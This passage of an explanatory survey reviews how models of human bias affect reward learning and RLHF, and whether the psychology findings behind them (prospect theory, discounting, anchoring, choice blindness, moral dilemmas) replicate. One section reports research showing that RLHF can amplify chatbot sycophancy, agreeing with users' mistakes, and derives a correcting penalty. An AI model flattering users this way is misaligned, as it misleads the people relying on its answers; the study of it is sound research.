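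When the system had the correct model of a person's irrationality, that irrationality often helped it infer what the person valued. In 20 randomly generated worlds, every kind of irrationality except the one based on prospect theory had at least one strength at which the system learned more than it did from a perfect planner. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead left the probability given to the true one close to the 25% expected from guessing. The typical probability was 44% for drivers who planned five steps ahead and 50% for those who planned three. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed sometimes went off the road to overtake, while far-sighted drivers merged in much the same way whatever they wanted.

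These results look worse for the Boltzmann-rational model than those of Shah and colleagues, whose exact calculation ignored people's biases and still collected most of the available reward when the planners were noise-free. Chan and colleagues used a score that heavily penalises confident errors about the rewards, whereas Shah and colleagues measured the reward collected. A system can be confidently wrong about the exact rewards and still choose good actions. All the people were simulated, because an experimenter cannot look up a real person's reward function.

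### Options the person never considered

A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping catches her eye. She does not notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A system that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this example to show what can happen when a system is wrong about which options a person was choosing between.

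One study simulated people showing a robot a route across a grid with lava in it, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes each person had considered. It tested five kinds of mistake in the list, with 24 cases of each. For every kind, the median loss compared with using the right list was zero. For four kinds, the average loss was between −0.04 and 0.23, where a negative number means the mistake helped. In the fifth kind, the robot's list included the best route, which the person had not considered, but left out some routes the person had considered. The average loss for this kind was 2.06, and the worst was 24.7.

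This combination can push the inference towards the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman knows of two savings accounts, paying 1% and 2%, and picks the one paying 2%. A system that assumes she chose between 2%, 3% and 4% will infer that she dislikes interest, because she took the lowest rate on its list. Adding the 1% account to the list would limit the mistake, since someone who strongly disliked interest would have picked that one. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards long lists of options.

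A milder case, with a loss of 0.67, came from an ordinary misunderstanding. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal.

### From a rater's bias to a chatbot's behaviour

Most of these results concern people moving through small worlds. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has a known list of options and no distant rewards to discount, so the worst cases above apply less directly. But the last step of RLHF, training the chatbot against the reward model, can turn a modest error in the reward into a large error in behaviour.

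*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues had found that raters are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Shapira and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than other answers. They also work out when raters' biases produce this gap under the Bradley–Terry model.

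Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good. The reward gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A chatbot that agreed with 20% of users' mistakes before training would agree with 65% of them afterwards.

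In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived the smallest correction to the reward that would stop sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty for agreement. Applying it requires a way to tell when an answer agrees with the user, but not a theory of why raters like agreement.

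### Where psychological evidence matters most

A designer gains little from measuring a person's overall level of random error, since a uniformly wrong β doesn't change the ranking. But if the person answers some questions more carefully than others, the inferred ranking may be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates this varying carefulness from the context, together with the reward.

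Evidence about what people notice and how far ahead they think is much more useful. Limits on attention and planning can make people consistently pass over a good option, and then more data of the same kind makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. The shopper's purchase cannot reveal that she overlooked the cheaper packet, but eye tracking or asking her afterwards could. Psychologists would not need to measure such limits exactly. Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann-rational model. So did a model that represented short-sightedness in the wrong mathematical form.

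Designers also need to know where raters go wrong. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a theoretical preprint, considers feedback that is misleading on some fraction of prompts. With a limited number of queries, a system may be unable to distinguish two sets of values that differ only on those prompts. It can distinguish them if it can identify the affected prompts and direct its queries there. Psychologists could help by testing which kinds of question mislead raters, such as those that require comparing interest rates.

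For some errors, a different form of feedback would help more than a better theory of the mind. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result that when raters want different things, comparisons of two answers cannot reveal how many hold each view. Identifying the groups of raters with different views requires rankings of at least three answers.

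## Whether the psychological findings replicate and generalise

A model of humans based on a fluke experimental result will be misspecified. To reduce this risk, Sarma and colleagues proposed in a 2017 commentary on AI safety and reproducibility that researchers identify the "linchpin" results about human values, those that would raise confidence in a whole body of work if they held up, and replicate them first. People would nominate studies on a wiki, and experts would debate the nominations until they agreed on what to test. Repeating an experiment can't settle every disagreement, so the proposal also included workshops and special journal issues on the most important controversies.

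Their first candidates were the findings behind theories of emotion such as Panksepp's and Barrett's. They did not list the biases in choices involving risk or delay that researchers build into models of humans.

Nobody appears to have carried out the project. Psychologists have since replicated hundreds of findings, but chose them for other reasons, such as whether a study could run in a web browser. Even so, several of these replications tested results that AI researchers use.

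### Three ways a finding can fail

Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result recurs. Some results do not recur, and others recur only with people and materials much like the original ones, so they do not generalise. A result can also describe the average of a group while fitting few of its members.

An average can even show a pattern that nobody in the group shows. Suppose Ana and Tom both discount exponentially, so neither ever makes a plan to wait for a reward and then abandons it. Each step of delay removes 10% of a reward's value for Ana and 50% for Tom. A reward of 100 is then worth:

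| Steps of delay | To Ana | To Tom | On average | Share of the average kept since the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70% |
| 2 | 81 | 25 | 53 | 76% |
| 3 | 73 | 13 | 43 | 81% |

The average falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it would under hyperbolic discounting. Someone who really discounted this way would take a reward of 5 now over 6.5 one step later, although three steps earlier they would have planned to wait. Ana always prefers to wait and Tom never does. A system that applied the group's curve to Tom would mistake his steady preference for a passing temptation, and might try to stop him from acting on it.

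Real data can hide similar differences. In the fishing hook experiments, for example, most individuals did not follow the average pattern.

### What the large replication projects found

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes an attempt by 270 researchers to repeat 100 studies from three leading journals. They used the original materials where they could and showed their plans to the original authors beforehand. If every original effect had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the 97 positive results should have recurred, but only 35 did.

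Many Labs 2, published in 2018, tested 28 classic and recent findings on 15,305 people in 125 samples across 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples took part in each test, which gave several thousand participants per finding, so chance is a poor explanation for the findings that failed to replicate.

The newest large assessment is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The researchers sampled papers at random from 54 journals but could replicate only those for which they found a willing and able team.

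| Project | Share of results that recurred | Typical original effect | Typical effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 36% of 97 findings | correlation of 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Many Labs 2 | 54% of 28 findings | Cohen's d of 0.60 | 0.15 |
| SCORE | 49% of 164 papers | correlation of 0.25 | 0.10 |

A result counts as replicated here if it is statistically significant and points in the same direction as the original. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions of replication, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The psychology papers did about as well as the rest, at 49%. Tim Parker, a biologist outside the project, told The New York Times (2026) that the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

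Replication rates also vary widely within psychology. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, half of the findings from cognitive psychology replicated (21 of 42), compared with a quarter of those from social psychology (14 of 55). Surprising results replicated less often than unsurprising ones.

In another part of SCORE, at least five new analysts reanalysed the original data from each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of these reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% produced nearly the same effect size. People asked to predict which findings would replicate were right more than three quarters of the time by the best measures. None of the three automated prediction systems was consistently effective, so designers have reason to be cautious about using software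 to choose which findings to trust.

Effects that shrink on replication matter as much as those that fail to replicate, because a designer who corrects for a bias needs to know its size. Suppose answer A's merits give it a lead of 0.90 and appearing first adds 0.20, for an observed lead of 1.10. If the published estimate of the advantage from appearing first is 0.49, subtracting it leaves 0.61, which is further from 0.90 than the uncorrected 1.10 is. Subtracting a published effect makes the estimate worse whenever that effect is more than twice the real one, and in all three projects the typical original effect was at least about twice the replicated one.

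Effect sizes will shrink somewhat when researchers replicate only positive results, because those include overestimates produced by chance. Tyner and colleagues also warn against treating a single failed replication as proof that the original claim was wrong. Nor does a successful replication prove the claim, because both studies may share a flaw that produces the same misleading result.

### Other people and other materials

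In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out that psychologists mostly study people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which they called WEIRD. In one analysis they cited, 96% of the participants in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which held only 12% of the world's people. Even visual perception can differ outside these countries. In one test, people compared two equal lines, one ending in arrowheads that pointed inwards and the other in arrowheads that pointed outwards. American students saw one line as about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari hardly saw a difference.

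Many Labs 2 is somewhat reassuring because its results differed little overall between more and less WEIRD samples, and a finding that failed in one place usually failed elsewhere too. The strongest effects varied most across samples. Critics object that the choice of findings and sites made the project a poor test of cultural differences.

Tal Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* (2022) argues that findings may fail to generalise beyond the materials used in a study, as well as beyond the people tested. In one of his examples, people watched a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber's face were worse at recognising it later. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with many people and confirmed the result, but they all used the same video. Yarkoni argues that they therefore learned about that video, but little about the effect of describing faces in general.

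A simplified formula shows why more participants do not help:

(uncertainty about the general effect)² = (variance between people / number of people) + (variance between materials / number of materials)

Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 1 between people and 0.3 between videos. With 2,000 people and one video, the standard error is √(0.0005 + 0.09), or about 0.30, almost all of it due to the video. With the same number of people and 20 videos, it falls to 0.07.

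Daniël Lakens, Duygu Uygun Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç replied that there is no such crisis. In their view, psychologists can propose a broad hypothesis and then try to refute it in new settings. They also argue that nobody could list every possible way to study a concept like memory, so researchers can't draw a representative sample of them. This is a good defence of how a theory develops over decades, but it helps a designer less, because she needs to know now how large a bias is for her raters and prompts.

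RLHF data often cover many prompts but few people, the reverse of the bank robbery experiment. OpenAI's comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts but came from a team of 40 contractors, so they are better evidence about other prompts than about other people.

Whether a context effect appears can depend on how the options are presented. When people choose between two options, adding a third that resembles one of them but is clearly worse often makes people favour the one it resembles. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that this typically happens when numbers describe every feature, such as a toaster oven's durability score of 7.2. The effect usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Other researchers replied that the effect was never supposed to occur under all conditions. But two chatbot answers are more like the photograph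 than the scores, so a designer cannot assume that the effect occurs when people compare them.

### Risky choices

Kahneman and Tversky supported prospect theory in 1979 with 20 choices, mostly between gambles. In one, 80% of their participants preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the gains became losses, 92% preferred the gamble. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the original choices to people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts.

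Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study of prospect theory with 4,098 participants. The original result appeared in 94% of the items and in 12 of the 13 comparisons between items on which the theory rests, though some effects were weaker than in 1979. They conclude that the theory's foundations replicate "beyond any reasonable thresholds", but they also found differences between countries and inconsistency within individuals. Many Labs 2 confirmed a related framing effect. More people said they would travel to another shop to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one, though the difference was smaller than in 1981.

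The evidence is strong for the direction of people's choices but weaker for the exact numbers that designers put into the equations. The standard value of 2.25 for loss aversion comes from a 1992 experiment on 25 graduate students, and loss aversion is not among the six departures from expected utility that the 1979 choices illustrated.

Later estimates vary. Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in 2024 and found an average of about 1.96. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalysed raw data from experiments on gambles that mixed gains and losses, and arrived at 1.31. With the rest of prospect theory's numbers unchanged, the smallest win that would persuade someone to risk losing £100 on a coin toss is:

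| Assumed loss aversion | Smallest acceptable win |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | £274 |
| 1.96 | £234 |
| 1.31 | £148 |

If the lowest figure described someone and an assistant used the highest, the assistant would turn down a chance to win £200 that the person would gladly take.

Part of the disagreement comes from the gambles that experimenters offer. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges of possible gains and losses. People seemed loss-averse when gains went up to $40 and losses only to $20. The effect disappeared when the ranges were equal and reversed when losses had the wider range. Perhaps people judge an amount partly by how it ranks among those they have recently seen. David Gal and Derek Rucker went further in 2018 and argued that the evidence does not show that losses generally have more impact than gains. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues responded in 2020 with several large samples in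 which most people were loss-averse, though how strongly depended on their age and knowledge.

How well prospect theory predicts choices also depends on how people learn the odds. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues let people discover the odds by trying out each option. These participants tended to choose as if they gave rare events too little weight, the opposite of what the theory predicts when people read the probabilities. A rater who has checked fifty chatbot answers without finding an error has also learned from experience, so she may give too little weight to a rare serious mistake, while a model based on written gambles would predict that she gives it too much.

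### Choices over time

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), by many of the same researchers as the prospect theory replication, reports on 13,629 people in 61 countries who chose between smaller amounts of money sooner and larger amounts later. The researchers tested for five departures from exponential discounting, including a stronger preference for money available immediately, and found them consistently across countries. People on lower incomes did not differ significantly from others, but national inequality and financial circumstances were linked to how often people chose to wait.

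People commonly depart from exponential discounting, but this does not establish why they do so. Daniel Read showed in 2001 that people discount a period more heavily in total if they consider it in several short parts. This can make someone look like a hyperbolic discounter even if their impatience does not rise as the reward approaches.

Money is also an odd stand-in for temptation, because a person who receives it today need not spend it today. In 2015 Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked the same people to divide both payments and tedious tasks between dates. They found little bias towards the present for money and considerably more for the tasks. The smoker and Alice at the doughnut shop face choices more like the tasks, so experiments with money may understate how often people abandon plans like theirs.

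### Anchoring and the Linda problem

Whether anchoring replicates depends on how people are given the number. The first Many Labs project, in 2014, retested 13 findings with 6,344 people. Participants who were told that the distance from San Francisco to New York was less than 6,000 miles gave much higher estimates than those who were told it was more than 1,500 miles. This question and three similar ones produced larger effects than the original experiment had.

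Numbers that people merely happen to see affect their judgments much less. In a 2008 experiment, participants predicted that a phone would make 58% of its sales in the United States when it was called the P97, and 52% when it was called the P17. Many Labs 2 repeated this with 6,826 people, who put the phone's share of sales in their own region at 50% for the P97 and 49% for the P17. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment on whether an arbitrary number affects the price people ask, and found a much weaker effect than the original. A rater who sees a colleague's score before giving her own will therefore probably move closer to it, but a number that happens to appear in an answer's text should matter little.

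Researchers have also replicated the result of the Linda problem, Horter and colleagues' opening example, many times. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, about 85% of people wrongly rated "bank teller and feminist" more probable than "bank teller". But when Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description, far fewer made the error. Some people may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer breaks no rule of probability. The error replicates, but its frequency depends heavily on the wording, so a system would need to take the wording of a question into account before discounting the answer.

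### Moral dilemmas

In the best-known moral dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people. Most people accept diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, but far fewer accept pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes the difference to a quick emotional response, which makes pushing someone feel wrong, and slower reasoning, which favours the sacrifice because it saves more lives.

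In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the responses of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem. In every country, people accepted diverting the trolley most readily and pushing the man least readily, but the share who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries. The participants had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas, so they did not represent their countries' populations.

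Greene and colleagues proposed in 2009 that people object more to killing one person to save several when the killer uses personal force, such as a push, and especially when the death is the means of saving the others. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Personal force made the killing less acceptable in all three groups of countries, by 0.59 points on a nine-point scale in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones.

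The combined effect of force and intention was less certain. Bago and colleagues measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, and required a value above 10. In the trolley dilemmas, the Bayes factor was about 150 billion for the Western data, 9.4 for the Southern data and 0.6 for the Eastern data. The Southern and Eastern results are inconclusive.

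The researchers excluded 80.6% of participants from the main analysis that produced these results, largely for already knowing such dilemmas or failing attention checks. When they kept the people who knew the dilemmas, the Eastern value reached only 2.9, while the Southern value rose to about 3 million.

None of this shows that two kinds of thinking produce the judgements. An early argument for Greene's theory was that people took longer to approve of harming someone up close, as though they had to overcome an emotional response. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed those data in 2009 and found that a few unusual dilemmas accounted for the difference. This is the problem with materials that Yarkoni describes. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer quickly while remembering a pattern of dots, then answer again in their own time. Most people who accepted the sacrifice in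 their final answer had also accepted it in their quick one.

This dispute matters to a designer who gives more weight to decisions people reach after longer thought, as some supporters of resource rationality would. If Greene is right, that rule will make an AI system more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but if Bago and De Neys are right, it will make much less difference in these dilemmas.

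### Two findings that did not hold up

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had resisted a bowl of chocolates soon gave up on a difficult puzzle. They concluded that self-control draws on a limited supply, and they called the state of having used it up ego depletion. A 2010 review of 198 tests found an average effect size (d) of 0.62. Later, 23 laboratories ran a shared experiment on 2,141 people and found a d of 0.04. In 2021 another 36 laboratories, working with a prominent supporter of the theory, found a d of 0.06.

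A designer who built the published effect into a model of tired raters in 2010, when this literature looked very convincing, would have been correcting for something close to zero. These experiments used short tasks, so raters may still get worse over a long day.

Social priming findings replicated no better. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed people with infrared sensors and found no such effect, except when the experimenters expected participants to slow down. Many Labs 2 repeated an experiment in which people trusted others less to save water when the instructions used the word "consumers" instead of "individuals". The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.87 in the original study and 0.12 in the replication.

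### The record side by side

| Finding | Use in AI | Replication record | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory's pattern of risky choices | Inferring how much people value uncertain rewards | 12 of 13 comparisons recurred across 19 countries | Choices differ when people learn the odds from experience |
| Loss aversion | Predicting which gambles people will refuse | Usually present, with average estimates from 1.3 to 2.0 | Size depends on the range of gains and losses on offer |
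| Steeper discounting of short delays | Telling temptation from preference, as in Evans and colleagues' planner | Departures from exponential discounting recurred across 61 countries | Averages can hide differences between people, and money may understate temptation |
| Anchoring | Correcting scores and estimates | Strong for direct numerical comparisons, weak or absent for incidental numbers | Depends on how people meet the number |
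| Conjunction fallacy (Linda) | Spotting biased feedback, as Horter and colleagues propose | Recurs with the original wording | Much rarer when people judge frequencies |
| Objection to personal force in moral dilemmas | Modelling moral judgement | Recurred in Western, Eastern and Southern countries | Does not establish the dual-process explanation |
| Ego depletion | Could have served as a model of rater fatigue | Nearly zero in two large tests | Short tasks may not resemble a day's work |
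| Social priming | Could have served to predict effects of stray words | Several well-known effects failed or shrank sharply | Experimenters' expectations may have produced some results |

### From gambles to long answers

None of these experiments had people read two long answers and pick the better one. The description of a gamble fits on one line and includes everything people need to know, while a rater may spend several minutes on text whose accuracy she can't check. Voudouris and colleagues write that the distortions found in research on biases also contaminate the feedback used to train AI systems. They add that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended language, so there is little direct evidence of which distortions carry over, or how strongly.

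Carsten Eickhoff came close to a direct test in 2018. He had online workers judge how relevant documents were to a search query, and changed the task in ways that should trigger anchoring, context effects and two other biases. The changes made the workers' judgements less accurate. Like judging a chatbot's advice, this task involves reading, but it is simpler.

Other researchers have tested people on the output of language models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that raters noticed fewer of the factual errors in answers written in a more assertive style. Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji found in 2023 that raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

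These experiments, like the votes for long answers on Scale AI's application, show that style can outweigh accuracy. They do not show that prospect theory or hyperbolic discounting applies to raters, and it is not obvious how either would, because a rater choosing between two answers faces no stated probabilities and no delayed reward. Those theories seem more useful for inferring what people want from how they save or eat than for correcting votes on chatbot answers.

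### Whether the findings AI uses are unusually sturdy

Defenders of psychological models can reply that a 49% replication rate is weak evidence about the findings they use. The large replication projects mostly retested new effects that few people had studied, whereas psychologists and economists have studied risky and delayed choice for decades. Experimenters can also ask each participant many questions about such choices, which gives a more precise result than asking one.

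The table supports this reply on the direction of the effects. The choice patterns described by prospect theory, departures from exponential discounting and the objection to personal force have recurred across many countries, and direct numerical anchoring was stronger in replications than in the original study. But researchers tend to organise tests on this scale for findings that are already famous, so these successes are weak evidence for a less familiar bias that a designer might find in a single paper. Even famous findings can fail to replicate, as ego depletion did.

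The table gives much less support for any particular effect size. Estimates of loss aversion range from barely above 1 to above 2, and the frequency of the Linda error depends on the wording. Knowing the direction of an effect can be enough to help, as it often was in Chan and colleagues' simulations, but a correction more than twice as large as it should be can still do harm.

Designers can reduce that danger by taking the form of a bias from psychology and measuring its strength in the people whose values they want to infer. To measure position bias, they only need to show the same answers in both orders. To measure loss aversion, they need to offer the same person gambles with several ranges of gains and losses. If her apparent loss aversion changes with the range, no single number describes her loss aversion.

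## Whether people have stable values to model

A designer who corrects for a bias has to assume that the person has a preference that the bias distorts. Suppose the woman with the student loan picks answer A when she reads A first and answer B when she reads B first. Subtracting the effect of position makes sense if she has a view of the two answers that doesn't depend on their order. But she may treat the decision as one about debt if she reads A first, and as one about interest rates if she reads B first. She would then have two views, and no underlying view for a correction to recover.

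Some psychologists think many preferences are like this. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic describe them as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering a question, from whatever it brings to mind. If this is common, the true preferences that Horter and colleagues look for behind biased choices will often not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' doubts about preferences would apply even if preferences were perfectly stable.

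### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic's best-known evidence, from 1971, comes from pairs of gambles such as these:

- **Safe gamble:** 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and 1 in 36 of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and 25 in 36 of losing $1.50.

The average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people chose the safe gamble but put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 participants, 73% did this every time they had chosen the safe gamble. The usual explanation is that people pay most attention to the chance of winning when choosing, but when naming a price they start from the amount they could win and adjust too little.

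Suppose a woman chooses the safe gamble over the long shot but prices the safe gamble at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. A system that learns from her choice will infer that she values the safe gamble more, and one that learns from her prices will infer the opposite. If she would trade at those prices, she could also lose money indefinitely. She would swap the long shot for the safe gamble, sell that for $3.50 and buy back the long shot for $5, losing $1.50 each time.

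Random error would produce some reversals, but it does not easily explain why most go one way. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, who hoped to discredit the finding, repeated the experiment with real money. About 70% of those who chose the safe gamble priced the long shot higher, while about 13% of those who chose the long shot priced the safe gamble higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found the pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, and many other researchers have reproduced it since.

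Not every famous example has been replicated. In 1993 Eldar Shafir reported that people tended to pick the parent with more striking good and bad points, whether they were asked which parent should get custody of a child or which should be refused it. Many Labs 2 did not replicate this result and found a small difference in the opposite direction.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Choice blindness experiments test whether people notice when someone secretly replaces what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it. In 3 of 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other face instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and often explained why they preferred a face they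 had rejected.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, adapted the trick to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come away and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. They were more likely to correct reversals of strong opinions, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale.

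Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with the kind of comparison that RLHF uses. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and wrote reasons for some of their choices. Four times per worker, the page asking for reasons showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one. Workers reported only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

People can choose an answer for a good reason and then forget which one they picked, so this does not show that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. The page displayed one answer, without its label or the rival answer, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the reasons they gave described the answer they had originally chosen, and in another 35.5% the reasons were too vague to match to either answer. Only 21% clearly described the substituted answer.

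People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and swapped 8 of their 30 choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time but correctly identified 84% when asked afterwards. Their pupils widened at swapped photographs even when they didn't report the swap. Most of those who had reported nothing said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

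The evidence that people noticed swaps without reporting them was weaker when the faces were black and white. A second group of 23 people identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, though their pupils again responded.

Choice blindness has been found many times, but its size depends heavily on the task. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about a tenth of swaps at the time, while children choosing toys noticed more than half. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports detection rates of 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 19% of swaps immediately and 61% by the end.

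People's later choices are better evidence that preferences are constructed than their failure to notice that the option they chose was swapped for another. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier findings that people can come to like an option they rejected more after being led to believe they chose it.

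### The same kidney dilemmas, day after day

Researchers can test how stable people's answers are without tricking them, by repeating the same questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 dilemmas, six of which appeared every time. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make the repeats harder to recognise.

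They measured how often a person departed from the answer they gave most often to the same dilemma.

| | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 82 |
| People analysed | 19 | 52 |
| Times each repeated dilemma appeared | up to 10 | up to 20 |
| Departures on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed | about 1% | 1% or less |
| Departures on dilemmas that divided people | 10% | 12–14% |

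The abstract gives a wider range for divisive dilemmas, 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two were consistent on all six repeated dilemmas. On the divisive dilemmas, some people gave the same answer every time and others split their answers evenly.

People's answers were less stable when the two patients had similar scores under a linear model the researchers fitted to each person's choices. This was the best predictor of changed answers, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap in scores and stability. Haste doesn't seem to have caused the changes, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. In one dilemma, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 for the others.

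Training a model on one session would mean treating every answer as settled. If a woman departs from her usual answer to a dilemma 14% of the time, her answers in two randomly chosen sessions will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The unstable answers are some of the most useful, because close calls show how someone weighs one consideration against another.

Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all pairs of patients. Models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only about six percentage points more than models of different people. But models trained on answers from a perfectly consistent rule agreed only about 88% of the time, so much of the disagreement comes from having just 60 answers per session. The researchers interpret the remaining gap as a sign that people changed how they decided. It could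 also come from people's random slips, since the consistent rule's answers contained none.

Wu's experiments with reward models suggest that errors in close calls are especially harmful. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. Ordinary wavering should do less harm, since a rater who wavers still gives her usual answer at least half the time. But a designer might not notice the problem, because reversing a random 10% of labels reduced one model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points.

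### Experience and reflection

Defenders of stable preferences reply that these experiments ask people about things they have barely considered. Hardly anyone has a settled view on decisions about kidneys or a price in mind for an unusual gamble, but people may develop these preferences with practice.

Evidence from markets provides some support. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people who had reversed their preferences, taking money from them as in the example above. After a few such trades, the reversals almost disappeared. In 2003 John List found that ordinary visitors to a sports-card show were reluctant to swap an item they had just been given for another of similar value. Professional dealers swapped nearly half the time, as they would if owning the item made no difference to them.

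However, people can learn to be consistent without discovering what they wanted all along. Someone who keeps losing money because her prices and choices conflict will make them agree, but she could do so by changing either one. In 2008, On Amir and Jonathan Levav found that the consistency people acquired by choosing repeatedly in one context did not reliably carry over to another.

A larger kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had the same difficulty. The 404 people analysed had completed three to five sessions and, on average, changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated dilemmas. People whose answers were fairly stable came to rely more heavily on the fact they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and considered less of the information. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone are not enough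 to tell which happened, and that a system should follow the change in the first case and perhaps ignore it in the second.

In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which principles of rational choice they wanted to follow, then showed them where their choices between gambles had broken those principles. People changed their choices more often than they gave up the principle. This suggests that they had standards by which some of their choices were mistakes, at least for principles simple enough to state in a sentence.

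### Broad values and particular choices

A person's concern for security or independence may last for decades, even if her view of two chatbot answers is fleeting. Psychologists often measure such concerns with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and reported in 2016 that people who gave a value more importance than others did at the start mostly still did so at the end.

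People's values change, but in a pattern that random answers would not produce. Anat Bardi and colleagues found in 2009 that when one value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to become more important too, and conflicting values less important. Values also changed more in people who had been through more life-changing events.

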